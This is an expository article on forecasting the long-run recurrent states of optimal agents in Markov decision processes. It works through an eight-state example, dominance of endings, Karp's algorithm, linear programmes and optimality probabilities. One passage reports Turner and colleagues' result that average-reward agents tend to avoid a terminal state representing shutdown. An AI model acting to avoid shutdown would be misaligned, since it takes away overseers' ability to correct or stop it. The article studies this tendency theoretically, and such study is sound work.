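# Predicting the long-run recurrent states that optimal agents settle into

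## The prediction problem and the terms it needs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in an environment over a series of steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. The model originated in operations research in the 1950s and is now a standard way to describe tasks in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Most research on MDPs is about finding the best way to act. In the prediction problem, an outside observer knows the environment, assumes that the agent acts optimally, and wants to know which states the agent will be in after a very long time.

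The observer may not know what the agent is rewarded for. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes two such situations. A developer may expect to deploy a system in a familiar environment but not yet know the exact form of its reward, and a researcher may want to reason about future systems whose details nobody knows yet. In both situations, most of the observer's information comes from the environment, because it limits how the agent's behaviour can end.

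### A small environment

Turner and colleagues prove theorems about what optimal policies tend to do across many reward functions and illustrate the theorems with an eight-state environment. Every transition in this environment is deterministic, so a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Start | O, L0 or R0 |
| O | O only |
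| L0 | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | L1 (stay) or L2 |
| L2 | L1 only |
| R0 | R1 or R2 |
| R1 | R1 (stay) or R2 |
| R2 | R2 (stay) or R1 |

L0 and R0 are entry states, which the agent passes through once on its way to the left or right pair. On the left, it can stay in L1 or alternate between L1 and L2, but it cannot stay in L2. On the right, it can stay in either state or move between them. The first move is irreversible because no path leads back to Start or connects any two of O, the left side and the right side.

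### Policies and rewards

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. "Go right from Start, go from R0 to R1, stay in R1" is only part of a policy, because a full policy also gives an action for the states this agent never visits. Policies here are deterministic and do not change over time unless the text says otherwise. The small environment has 96 of them, since the agent has three actions at Start, two at each of L0, L1, R0, R1 and R2, and one at each of O and L2.

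A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. For example, a reward function might assign 1 to R1 and 0 to every other state. To call a policy optimal, the observer also needs a way to add up rewards over an endless future. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) name two major ways to do this in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*.

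The first uses a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies reward for each step of delay. If the agent visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted total is

r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + …

Suppose γ = ½ and the reward function gives 1 to R1 and 0 to every other state. An agent that walks from Start through R0 to R1 and stays there collects its first reward at step 2, for a total of ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½, which is the most any policy can achieve.

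The second is average reward, the long-run reward per step. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) calls it the gain and defines it as the expected total reward over the first N steps, divided by N, as N goes to infinity. The agent that settles in R1 has an average reward of 1. If L1 gave 1 and L2 gave 0, an agent alternating between them would have an average reward of ½.

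The two criteria give different weight to rewards the agent collects before it settles. Suppose that R0 carries a bonus of 1,000. The agent crosses R0 once, so the bonus adds 1,000/N to its average over N steps, which approaches zero as N grows. With γ = ½, the same bonus is worth 500 at Start, far more than anything the agent could collect afterwards from states worth 0 or 1. An observer predicting an average-reward agent can therefore ignore what happens on the way and consider only the states it settles into. Dewanto and Gallagher note that discounting is nevertheless the more popular criterion in reinforcement learning, although they consider it problematic in environments with no inherent discounting.

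### States the agent leaves and states it keeps

Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. In *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2026) call a state of such a chain recurrent if an agent that starts there is certain to return, and transient otherwise. Under the policy that goes right and stays in R1, R1 is recurrent, while Start and R0 are transient. Equivalently, the expected number of visits to a state, starting from that state, is infinite if the state is recurrent and finite if it is transient.

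A recurrent class is a set of recurrent states that all lead to one another and that the agent never leaves under its policy. If the policy is to alternate between L1 and L2, the two states form one recurrent class. If the policy is to stay in L1, the class is L1 alone and L2 becomes transient. Whether a state is recurrent or transient therefore depends on the policy as well as the map.

It also covers states the agent will never visit. O is recurrent under every policy, including those that go right from Start, because an agent placed in O would remain there. *Unichain* is the usual word for a Markov chain with a single recurrent class and perhaps some transient states, and *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) calls the other cases *multichain*. Every policy in the small environment produces a multichain process, with at least one recurrent class in O, at least one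 on the left and at least one on the right. The observer has to find the class the agent reaches from its starting point.

Recurrent states also have a period, the greatest common divisor of the numbers of steps in which the agent can return. An agent that alternates between L1 and L2 can return to L1 after 2, 4, 6 and so on steps, so the period is 2. For an agent that stays in L1, the period is 1. The period matters to an observer who wants to predict the state at a particular step. An alternating agent that went from L0 to L1 is in L1 at every even step, including step 1,000. If it had gone from L0 to L2, it would be in L2 at step 1,000. Either way, the agent spends half its time in each of L1 and L2, and that share is more stable to forecast than the position at step 1,000.

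Two further terms describe the environment and do not depend on the policy. A 1-cycle is a state in which the agent can choose to remain forever, such as L1, R1 or R2. A terminal state is one that no action can leave, such as O. Every terminal state is a 1-cycle, since the agent can only stay there. Modellers often use terminal states to represent shutdown or the end of a game. For example, Turner and colleagues model the "game over" screen of Pac-Man as a terminal state.

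### Why behaviour ends in repetition

Suppose that a deterministic environment has n states. After n steps the agent has occupied n + 1 positions, counting the first, so by the pigeonhole principle it has visited at least one state twice. The policy prescribes the same action on both visits, and that action leads to the same next state, so the agent repeats the sequence between the two visits forever. Its history therefore consists of a stretch without repetition followed by a cycle, which may be as short as a single state.

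An agent in an environment of n states therefore enters its cycle within n − 1 steps, so the observer never has to wait longer than that. In the small environment the wait is at most three steps, because the longest routes, such as Start, R0, R1, R2 and then R2 forever, reach their final state at step 3.

The argument needs a policy that does not change over time. An agent whose policy depends on the time could spend one step in R1, two in R2, four in R1, eight in R2, and so on, doubling each time. It never enters a cycle, and the share of its time spent in R1 keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Yu and Heidt give the standard justification for excluding such agents, which is that some fixed deterministic policy is already optimal under the usual criteria. But the doubling agent can be optimal too. If R1 and R2 carry the same reward and no other state carries more, it earns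 exactly as much as an agent that stays in one of them. The assumption of a fixed policy therefore matters when several endings are tied for best, but not when one is strictly best.

When transitions are random, the same state and action can lead to different next states, so the agent need not follow a fixed cycle, but it does settle into a recurrent class. The reasoning is close to the pigeonhole argument. The agent makes infinitely many visits in total, but there are finitely many states and each transient state receives only finitely many visits, so the agent must eventually enter a recurrent class, which it never leaves. Inside the class it may move irregularly, but the share of time it spends in each state converges.

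Suppose the action to stay in L1 succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise sends the agent to L2, from which it returns at the next step. The recurrent class now consists of L1 and L2. The agent enters L2 on average once for every ten visits to L1, so in the long run it spends 10/11 of its time in L1 and 1/11 in L2. The period is 1, because the agent can return to L1 after one step or after two.

Chance can also decide which recurrent class the agent reaches, so even an observer who knows the policy exactly may have to give probabilities for where the agent ends up. Suppose the action "left" at Start fails half the time and leaves the agent where it is, leads to L0 with probability 1/3, and leads to O with probability 1/6. An agent that keeps trying makes two attempts on average, so it reaches L0 with probability 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 and O with probability 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. Lee and Ryu give the general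 calculation in matrix form. It multiplies the expected number of visits to each transient state by the probability of entering each recurrent class from there, and then by the long-run shares within that class. Transient states get a share of zero.

The agent's own choices can also be random, and where it ends up is sometimes very sensitive to their probabilities. For example, an agent in R1 might move to R2 with a small probability ε at each step and always stay in R2 once there. It remains in R1 forever if ε is zero, but is certain to end in R2 even if ε is only one in a million. Lee and Ryu note that average reward can jump in this way as a policy changes, and that the jumps disappear among policies that give every action a positive probability. All such policies share the same recurrent classes, which in the small environment are O alone, L1 with L2, and R1 with R2.

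### Forecasting a choice and forecasting an ending

An observer could ask which way the agent will turn at Start, or where it will finally settle. Answering one question often only partly answers the other. If the agent goes right, it may end by staying in R1, staying in R2, or alternating between them. If it ends by staying in R2, it must have gone right at Start, but it could have moved from R0 to R2 directly or through R1. An agent that maximises average reward is indifferent between these two routes. The environment's 96 policies produce only eleven different routes from Start, which lead to six endings.

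Turner and colleagues warn against reading a forecast of where agents tend to end up as a forecast of how they get there. Their results for average reward cover only where agents end up. One result is that, when several 1-cycles are within reach, agents tend not to stay in any particular one. Their example is a robot that can move around a room and could idle at its centre. The robot is unlikely to come to rest on that exact spot, but it may well drive across it. Similarly, an agent bound for R2 may pass through R1 even though it could stay there.

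For some states, entering and ending there are the same thing. An agent that enters O ends there, so a forecast that it will end elsewhere is also a forecast that it will never enter O. This lets Turner and colleagues go from a claim about where agents end to a claim about how they behave, which is that average-reward agents tend to avoid a terminal state that represents shutdown. The same reasoning applies whenever a choice permanently cuts the agent off from some of its endings. At Start, each of the three moves leads to its own set of endings, so the first move can be inferred from the final state.

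How often real environments contain such forks is an empirical question. Turner and colleagues consider them reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Yu and Heidt consider irreversibility pervasive, and give the example of a machine that descends a steep slope and cannot climb back. If an agent can always return to earlier states, predicting where it will end up reveals little about any single action.

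The observer first lists the endings that the environment allows from the given start. If the reward is known, the observer then finds the best ending, and if it is not, assigns a probability to each. Both tasks are simplest for average reward, so the observer starts with that case and then corrects for discounting if the agent cares about when its rewards arrive. The observer next chooses what to report, such as a single state, a cycle, or the share of time spent in each state, and finally tests the forecast on agents that are not perfectly optimal.

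## Listing the possible endings and finding the best one for a known reward

An observer can describe an ending by the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. Turner and colleagues call this set of shares a recurrent state distribution and derive it from discounted visits. For a given policy and starting state, a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. These counts sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) across all states, so multiplying them by 1−γ gives shares that sum to 1. The recurrent state distribution is the limit of these shares as γ approaches 1.

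Suppose the agent goes from Start through L0 to L1 and then alternates between L1 and L2. It is in L1 at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on, and in L2 at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on.

| State | Share at discount rate γ | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1−γ | 0.1000 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| L0 | γ(1−γ) | 0.0900 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| L1 | γ²/(1+γ) | 0.4263 | 0.4925 | ½ |
| L2 | γ³/(1+γ) | 0.3837 | 0.4876 | ½ |

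As γ approaches 1, the share of the states that the agent visits only once goes to zero, and so does the advantage that L1 has from coming first. If the agent goes from L0 to L2 instead, the last two formulas are swapped, but the limit is the same. In a finite environment, the observer gets the same limit by computing the fraction of the first N steps that the agent spends in each state and letting N grow.

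A policy's average reward is the dot product of its recurrent state distribution with the reward function, which means multiplying each state's share by its reward and adding up the results. This holds because the discounted total reward is the dot product of the discounted visits with the rewards, and multiplying by 1−γ and letting γ tend to 1 turns the total into the average reward and the visits into the recurrent state distribution. An observer who knows the reward function can therefore compute the average reward of each ending and forecast the ending where it is highest.

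The shares matter most when every policy keeps the agent moving through the whole environment. Ortner's *Linear Dependence of Stationary Distributions in Ergodic Markov Decision Processes* studies environments in which every policy leads from any state to any other. Each policy then has a single stationary distribution, which is the same wherever the agent starts and gives every state a positive share of the agent's time. These environments have no dead ends to choose between, so the observer can only forecast how the agent divides its time.

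### The six endings and dominance

The eleven routes from Start in the small environment lead to six recurrent state distributions.

| Ending | Long-run shares | Average reward | Policies with this ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in O | O: 1 | r(O) | 32 |
| Stay in L1 | L1: 1 | r(L1) | 16 |
| Alternate between L1 and L2 | L1: ½, L2: ½ | ½r(L1) + ½r(L2) | 16 |
| Stay in R1 | R1: 1 | r(R1) | 12 |
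| Stay in R2 | R2: 1 | r(R2) | 12 |
| Alternate between R1 and R2 | R1: ½, R2: ½ | ½r(R1) + ½r(R2) | 8 |

The number of policies that lead to an ending is a poor guide to how likely that ending is. A third of all policies end in O, but only because an agent that goes to O never uses the choices its policy makes on the left and right.

An agent that alternates between R1 and R2 earns the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the larger one, so for any reward function, staying in R1 or staying in R2 is at least as good. Turner and colleagues call such an ending dominated. An ending is undominated if it is the unique best one for at least one reward function.

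The alternation between L1 and L2 is undominated because the agent cannot stay in L2. If L2 has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the agent averages ½ per step by alternating and earns nothing in any other ending. The other four endings are 1-cycles, and each is the unique best ending when only its own state has a reward. Turner and colleagues prove the same for any 1-cycle that the agent can reach with certainty.

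An ending is dominated exactly when its distribution is a weighted average of other distributions on the list. Its average reward is then the same weighted average of theirs, so it cannot exceed all of theirs. Otherwise, a hyperplane separates its distribution from the others, and the hyperplane's coefficients give a reward function for which that ending is the unique best.

Turner and colleagues show that the observer can delete dominated endings without lowering the best achievable average reward. If several endings tie for best, a very small change to the rewards can break the tie in favour of one of them without making a previously worse ending the best. The favoured ending is then the unique best for the changed rewards, so it is undominated, and it was already among the best for the original rewards. A dominated ending can still be optimal, but only in a tie. For example, alternating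 between R1 and R2 is optimal only if R1 and R2 carry the same reward and no other ending earns more.

The number of endings this removes depends on where the agent can stay. Suppose it can move from any of four states to any of the four, including the one it is in. There are 4⁴ = 256 policies. To count the different trajectories from a fixed start, let j be the number of different states the agent visits. In an environment of n states it can visit them in (n−1)!/(n−j)! orders, and it can then loop back to any of the j. The total is

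Σ j·(n−1)!/(n−j)!, for j from 1 to n.

With n = 4 this gives 1 + 6 + 18 + 24 = 49 trajectories. They end in 24 different cycles, but cycles that pass through the same states in a different order spend the same share of time in each state, so there are only 15 recurrent state distributions, one for each non-empty set of states. Only the four that stay in a single state are undominated. Likewise, of the 49 trajectories, only the four that go straight to a state and stay there can be uniquely best for a discounting agent. With ten states there are 8,877,691 trajectories, of which ten are undominated.

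Dominance removes far fewer distributions when the agent cannot stay where it is. Without the option to stay, the four states allow 11 distributions, and the six that alternate between two states are undominated. The other five are dominated because a cycle through three or four states is always a weighted average of such alternations.

### Searching the graph for the best cycle

When the reward is known and the transitions are deterministic, the observer can find the best ending without listing them all. The environment is a directed graph, with an arrow for each possible move. The observer keeps the states that the agent can reach from its start and splits them into strongly connected parts, which are the largest sets of states in which every state can reach every other. Every cycle lies inside one part, so the observer finds the cycle with the highest mean reward in each part and forecasts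 the best of these.

In the small environment, Start, L0 and R0 each form their own part and contain no cycle, so the agent cannot end there. The other parts are O, L1 with L2, and R1 with R2. Suppose the rewards are 0.5 for O, 0.2 for L1, 0.9 for L2, 0.4 for R1 and 0.6 for R2. The best average reward per step is 0.5 in O, 0.55 on the left by alternating between L1 and L2, and 0.6 on the right by staying in R2. The forecast is therefore R2. L2 has the highest reward of any state, but the agent can spend only half its time there. If the reward of L2 rose above 1, the forecast would change to the alternation on the left.

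The gap between the best and second-best endings determines how accurately the observer needs to know the rewards. The shares of an ending add up to 1, so an error of at most e in every reward changes its average by at most e. The forecast therefore will not change if the gap is larger than 2e. The gap here is 0.05, so errors below 0.025 cannot change the answer.

Computer scientists usually search for the cycle with the lowest mean cost rather than the highest mean reward. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Approximating the minimum cycle mean*, describe this problem as "basically equivalent" to solving a deterministic MDP. They also explain why the search can leave out cycles that pass through a state twice. Any such cycle splits into simple cycles, which visit each of their states once, and its mean is a weighted average of their means, so at least one of them is at least as good.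 Checking every simple cycle is still impractical. A graph in which every state leads to every state, including itself, has 24 simple cycles if there are four states and 1,112,083 if there are ten.

### Karp's algorithm

Karp (1978) showed how to compute the best mean without listing the cycles. The method works on one strongly connected part at a time. Let n be the number of states in the part, and choose any of them as the source. Let Fₖ(v) be the largest total reward the agent can collect on a walk of exactly k moves from the source to v, where each move earns the reward of the state it leaves. In its maximising form, Karp's formula is

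best mean = max over v of [ min over k of (Fₙ(v) − Fₖ(v)) / (n − k) ], for k from 0 to n−1.

The observer skips any v that no walk of n moves reaches, and any k for which no walk of k moves reaches v. The observer sets F₀ to 0 at the source, then computes the other values in increasing order of k. Fₖ(v) is the largest value of Fₖ₋₁(u) + r(u) over all states u with a move to v.

In a three-state example, states A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 4. From A, the agent can stay or move to B. From B it can only move to C, and from C it can move to A or B. With A as the source, the values are as follows.

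| Moves k | Fₖ(A) | Fₖ(B) | Fₖ(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no walk | no walk |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | no walk |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

For example, F₃(B) is 7 because the agent can reach C in two moves with a total of 3 and then collect 4 as it moves to B. Since n is 3, the observer compares the last row with the rows above it:

- For A, the ratios are 7/3, 5/2 and 3, so the minimum is 7/3.
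- For B, they are 5/2 and 3, so the minimum is 5/2.
- For C, the only ratio is 2.

The largest minimum is 5/2, at B. The best three-move walk to B is A, B, C, B, which contains the cycle between B and C. This cycle earns (1 + 4)/2 = 5/2 per step, compared with 2 for staying in A and 7/3 for cycling through all three states.

The proof begins by subtracting the best mean from every reward. This lowers both sides of the formula by the same amount, so it is enough to consider a graph whose best mean is zero. No cycle in that graph has a positive total, so going round a cycle never improves a walk, and some walk of fewer than n moves achieves π(v), the best total of any walk to v. A walk of n moves to v cannot do better than π(v), so the smallest of the ratios for v is at most zero, and it is exactly zero if Fₙ(v) = π(v). Some state always satisfies this condition. The agent can take a best walk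 to a state on a cycle with total zero and then go round the cycle repeatedly. Each initial part of this walk is a best walk to the state where it stops, so the state reached after n moves satisfies the condition.

 The first n moves are always enough, however long the cycle is.

The observer can find the ending from the best walk of n moves to the deciding state. This walk has more positions than there are states, so it contains a cycle. Every cycle on it is optimal, because removing a worse cycle would leave a walk better than the best one. Karp says to take the cycle of length n − k, where k is the deciding number of moves. When several values of k tie, the walk may contain no cycle of that length, so taking any cycle on it is safer.

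Karp's algorithm takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of possible moves. Chatterjee and colleagues say its main drawback is that it takes this long even on easy graphs. Their own approximation algorithm, which requires non-negative costs, finds a cycle whose mean cost is within a chosen percentage of the lowest. This is good enough for forecasting the agent's average reward or cost, but less so for forecasting where the agent will end up, because a cycle within one per cent of the best may lie in a different part of the environment.

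### Random transitions and the linear programme

When transitions are random, a policy may not produce a fixed cycle, so the observer searches over long-run frequencies instead. Let x(s, a) be the share of all steps at which the agent is in state s and takes action a, and let p(s′ | s, a) be the probability that this action leads to s′. The best average reward is the solution of a linear programme, which is a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints:

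- maximise Σ r(s)·x(s, a) over all states and actions
- for every state s′, Σ x(s′, a) over all actions equals Σ x(s, a)·p(s′ | s, a) over all states and actions
- the x(s, a) are non-negative and add up to 1.

The middle line is a balance condition, which requires the agent to enter and leave each state equally often. Summing the solution over actions gives a recurrent state distribution.

Suppose again that trying to stay in L1 succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise sends the agent to L2. Let a be the share of steps at which the agent tries to stay in L1, b the share at which it moves from L1 to L2 on purpose, and c the share it spends in L2. The agent must enter L2 as often as it leaves, so c = 0.1a + b. The three shares add up to 1, so 1.1a + 2b = 1. The two extreme solutions are a = 10/11 with b = 0, and a = 0 with b = ½. The agent's average reward is (10·r(L1) + r(L2))/11 if it always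 tries to stay and (r(L1) + r(L2))/2 if it always moves. Trying to stay is better exactly when L1 has the higher reward. The recurrent class contains both L1 and L2 in either case, so knowing only the class isn't enough to tell whether the agent spends 10/11 or ½ of its time in L1.

The balance condition also rules out places the agent can stay in for a long time but not forever. Suppose staying in R1 succeeds 99 times in 100 and otherwise drops the agent into O. An agent that keeps trying to stay remains in R1 for 100 steps on average, but then spends the rest of time in O. Its average reward is therefore r(O), however large r(R1) is. In the linear programme, any positive share for this action would create a steady flow into O with no flow back, so the share must be zero.

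Another common method is value iteration, which computes the best total reward over 1 step, then 2 steps, and so on. The total divided by the number of steps approaches the best average as the number of steps grows, but the policy obtained this way is less reliable. Schweitzer and Federgruen (1977), in *The Asymptotic Behavior of Undiscounted Value Iteration in Markov Decision Problems*, study the difference between the best total over n steps and n times the best average, and find that it may never converge when the best policies are periodic. If L2 has a reward of 1 and all other states have 0, an agent that starts in L1 can collect n/2 over n steps when n is even and (n−1)/2 when n is odd, so the difference alternates between 0 and −½ forever. They also cite an example by Lanery in which the policies that look best over long horizons do not maximise average reward.

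### When the ending depends on the start and on chance

The linear programme above has no starting state, so its solution is the best ending anywhere in the environment, which the agent may be unable to reach. If R2 has the highest reward, the solution is to stay in R2, even for an agent that starts in L0 and can never leave the left side. With deterministic transitions, the observer can fix this by deleting the states that the agent cannot reach. With random transitions, the agent may reach a good ending only with some probability, and the programme needs a second set of variables to track this.

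For states that the agent eventually leaves, let y(s, a) be the expected number of times it takes action a in s. The observer keeps the balance condition and adds one more equation for every state s′:

Σ x(s′, a) + Σ y(s′, a) = start(s′) + Σ y(s, a)·p(s′ | s, a)

Here start(s′) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The right-hand side is the probability that arrives in s′, and the left-hand side splits it into the part that settles there and the part that moves on.

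In the earlier example, the action "left" at Start fails half the time, leads to L0 with probability 1/3 and to O with probability 1/6. For an agent that keeps trying, the equation at Start becomes y = 1 + ½y, which again gives an average of two attempts. If the agent stays in L1 after reaching it, its recurrent state distribution is therefore 2/3 for L1 and 1/3 for O. Suppose the agent can also go directly to O or R0 without risk.

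Now suppose the rewards are 0.8 for L1, 0.6 for R1, 0.5 for O and 0 elsewhere. Going left gives an average reward of 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.7, compared with 0.6 for staying in R1 and 0.5 for going straight to O. The agent therefore goes left and ends in O one time in three, although it would never choose O over R1. An observer who compared only the rewards of the three places would predict that the agent always ends in L1. If the reward for O were 0, going left would give an average of only 0.53, and the agent would settle in R1 even though L1 has a higher reward.

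Schweitzer and Federgruen calculate the average reward from a given start by weighting the average reward of each recurrent class by the probability of entering it. The result is an expectation over runs, so the long-run average of a single run may differ from it. In the example, the expectation is 0.7 per step, but two thirds of runs average 0.8 in the long run and the other third average 0.5.

If a class is periodic, the observer may also want to know which states the agent occupies at even and at odd steps. Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Persistent-Transient Policy Evaluation for Markov Chains via Minimal Peripheral Quotients*, show how to calculate this for a known policy, so the observer has to find the optimal policy first. For each start, they compute the probability of entering each recurrent class at each point of its cycle, corrected for the number of steps the agent took to get there.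 Suppose the agent keeps trying to go left, moves from L0 to L1, and then alternates between L1 and L2. If it succeeds on an odd-numbered attempt, which has probability 4/9, it is in L1 at every later even step. If it succeeds on an even-numbered attempt, which has probability 2/9, it is in L2 at those steps. At step 1,000 it is therefore almost exactly twice as likely to be in L1 as in L2, although its recurrent state distribution gives 1/3 to each of L1, L2 and O. Xu and Aggarwal also estimate these probabilities from samples when the observer has a simulator but no exact transition probabilities.

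### Ties between endings

If several endings tie for the highest average reward, assuming the agent is optimal does not determine which one it settles into. The observer can forecast only the set of states that are recurrent under at least one policy with maximal average reward. Schweitzer and Federgruen call this set R* and show that it is the same whether or not randomized policies are allowed.

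A single deterministic policy may cover only part of R*. Suppose a hub leads to two rooms, each room leads only back to the hub, and all three states carry the same reward. Under a deterministic policy, the agent alternates between the hub and one room, but R* contains both rooms. Schweitzer and Federgruen prove that there is always a randomized policy with maximal average reward that covers all of R*. In this example, any policy that picks each room with positive probability does so.

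R* covers every possible start, so the observer has to narrow it down to the states that fit the agent's actual start. Let the rewards be 1 for L1, R1 and R2, 0.5 for O, and 0 elsewhere. R* then contains O as well as L1, R1 and R2, because an agent that starts in O can do no better than stay there. An agent at Start would halve its average reward by going to O, so the forecast from Start is L1, R1 or R2. In general, the observer keeps the states of R* that the agent can reach without ever lowering the best average reward still available to it.

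Schweitzer and Federgruen note that finitely many calculations are enough to find R*. In a strongly connected part of a deterministic environment, the observer first computes the best mean g and then gives each state a relative value v(s), which satisfies

v(s) = max over possible next states s′ of [ r(s) − g + v(s′) ].

R* consists of the states on cycles made up only of moves that achieve the maximum. In the example of A, B and C, g is 5/2 and the relative values are −½, 0 and 3/2. The moves that achieve the maximum are A to B, B to C and C to B, so R* contains B and C. If the reward of A rises from 2 to 2.5, the relative value of A becomes 0 and all five moves achieve the maximum, so R* contains all three states. Staying in A, alternating between B and C, and going round all three states then earn the same average reward, although the last is dominated.

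Breaking ties between optimal actions separately in each state can produce a policy that is not optimal. In the environments that Ortner studies, where every policy visits every state, his results imply that an agent can follow one optimal policy in some states and another in the rest and still be optimal. This fails in environments with transient states. Suppose two states carry no reward, and from each of them the agent can move to the other or to a goal with reward 1 that it never leaves. One optimal policy goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, and another goes from the second state to the first and then to the goal. An agent that follows the first policy in the first state and the second policy in the second state moves back and forth between them forever and earns nothing.

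How often ties occur depends on where the rewards come from. Turner and colleagues show that if the rewards follow a continuous probability distribution, two different endings tie for best with probability zero. Hand-written rewards are often 1 at a goal and 0 everywhere else, which makes ties common. In the extreme case where only R0 carries a reward, every ending has an average reward of zero. The forecast then excludes only Start, L0 and R0, even though a discounting agent with the same reward would certainly go right.

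## Assigning probabilities when the reward is unknown

An observer who does not know the agent's reward function can assign a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Each reward function makes at least one ending best, so this distribution leads to a forecast of endings. Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of a set of endings as the probability that at least one ending in the set has the highest average reward.

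When several endings tie for the highest reward, each counts as optimal. Suppose the observer knows that one of the eight states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, and considers each state equally likely to have the reward. If the reward is on Start, L0 or R0, every ending earns zero, so every ending is optimal. O is also optimal if the reward is on O, so it is optimal with probability 4/8, as is each of the other undominated endings. These probabilities add up to 2.5, so each is only an upper limit on the chance that the agent ends there. Under a continuous distribution, such ties have probability zero, so the probabilities add up to 1 and the observer can use them as a forecast.

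### Exact probabilities for independent uniform rewards

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Let x be the reward of O. For O to be the best ending, R1 and R2 must both have rewards below x, which has probability x². The agent must also earn less than x on the left, whether it stays in L1 or alternates. This requires r(L1) < x and r(L1) + r(L2) < 2x, and the probability G(x) of both is the area of a region in the unit square:

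- G(x) = (3/2)x² for x up to ½
- G(x) = 2x − ½x² − ½ for x from ½ to 1.

The formula changes at ½ because, above that point, L2 can have any reward at all if the reward of L1 is low enough. Averaging over x gives

P(O) = ∫₀¹ x²·G(x) dx = 3/320 + 217/960 = 113/480,

where 3/320 is the integral of (3/2)x⁴ from 0 to ½ and 217/960 is the integral of 2x³ − ½x⁴ − ½x² from ½ to 1. The calculation for R1 and for R2 is the same.

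Staying in L1 is best only if L1 has the highest reward of the five states, because a higher reward in L2 would make alternating better than staying. The probability that staying in L1 is best is ∫₀¹ x⁴ dx = 1/5.

Alternating between L1 and L2 is best if L2 has a higher reward than L1 and their mean m exceeds the rewards of O, R1 and R2, which has probability m³ for a given m. The density of m, restricted to cases where L2 has the higher reward, is 2m up to ½ and 2(1−m) above it. The probability is therefore

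∫ 2m⁴ dm from 0 to ½, plus ∫ 2(1−m)m³ dm from ½ to 1, which is 1/80 + 13/160 = 3/32.

| Ending | Optimality probability | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in O | 113/480 | 0.235 |
| Stay in L1 | 1/5 | 0.200 |
| Alternate between L1 and L2 | 3/32 | 0.094 |
| Stay in R1 | 113/480 | 0.235 |
| Stay in R2 | 113/480 | 0.235 |
| Alternate between R1 and R2 | 0 | 0 |

O is more likely than L1 even though each is a single state. O can be the best ending even when L2 has a higher reward than O, since the agent can spend at most half its time in L2.

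Adding up the probabilities of the endings behind each first move shows that the agent goes right with probability 0.471, left with probability 0.294 and to O with probability 0.235. The observer should bet on "right" if asked for a direction. If asked for a single ending, the observer's best guess is O, R1 or R2, each of which is wrong about three times in four.

Replacing the uniform distribution with another continuous one changes the probabilities only within limits. As long as the draws are independent, L1 and L2 each have a 1/5 probability of having the highest of the five rewards. If L2 is highest and L1 is second (probability 1/20), alternating is always best. If L2 is highest and another state is second, alternating is best only if L2 is far enough ahead. When a few rewards are far higher than the rest, alternating is nearly always best if L2 is highest, so its probability approaches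 1/5. When a few are far lower than the rest, its probability approaches 1/20. O, R1 and R2 share the remaining probability equally, so each has between 0.20 and 0.25. With exponentially distributed rewards, for example, alternating has probability 77/600, or 0.128, and O has 403/1800, or 0.224.

### Comparing endings without choosing a distribution

Turner and colleagues wanted results that hold for every reward function, so they compared each one with its rearrangements. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions made by permuting its values among the states. With eight states that all have different rewards, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. If one state has a reward of 1 and the other seven have 0, the orbit has eight members.

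Let D and D′ be two sets of endings. Turner and colleagues say that D is optimal at least as often as D′ for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make D but not D′ optimal as make D′ but not D optimal. They apply the same definition to distributions over reward functions, comparing the probability that D is optimal with the probability that D′ is optimal under each rearranged distribution.

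Their main theorem for average reward, theorem 6.13, gives two conditions under which D is optimal at least as often as D′ in this sense:

- **D contains a copy of D′.** There is an involution, a rearrangement that swaps some states in pairs and leaves the others in place, which turns every ending in D′ into an ending in D.
- **The supports are disjoint.** No ending in D or D′ shares a state with an undominated ending outside both sets.

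If D also contains an undominated ending that is not part of the copy, then in at least one orbit the members that favour D strictly outnumber those that favour D′.

In the small environment, let D′ be the endings on the left and D the endings on the right. The involution swaps L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, so staying in L1 becomes staying in R1, and alternating on the left becomes alternating on the right. The only undominated ending outside both sets is O, which shares no state with them. Staying in R2 is also undominated, but it is not part of the copy of D′. Both conditions hold, so ending on the right is optimal at least as often as ending on the left, and the reverse is false.

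To prove the theorem, suppose that a reward function R makes an ending in D′ optimal, with average reward v, and makes no ending in D optimal. Apply the involution to the rewards as well, so that each pair of swapped states also exchanges rewards. The involution can leave in place any state that appears in neither D′ nor its copy. Under the new rewards:

1. The copy of the optimal ending earns v, because the agent's time and the rewards have moved together. This copy belongs to D.
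2. Each ending in D′ earns what its copy earned under R. The copy belongs to D, so this is less than v.
3. Each undominated ending outside D and D′ earns what it earned before, which is at most v, because it visits none of the swapped states.

An ending in D is therefore optimal under the new rewards, and no ending in D′ is. Swapping the rewards back recovers R, so different reward functions never produce the same new one. Every member of the orbit that favours D′ therefore has its own partner that favours D, so those that favour D′ cannot be in the majority.

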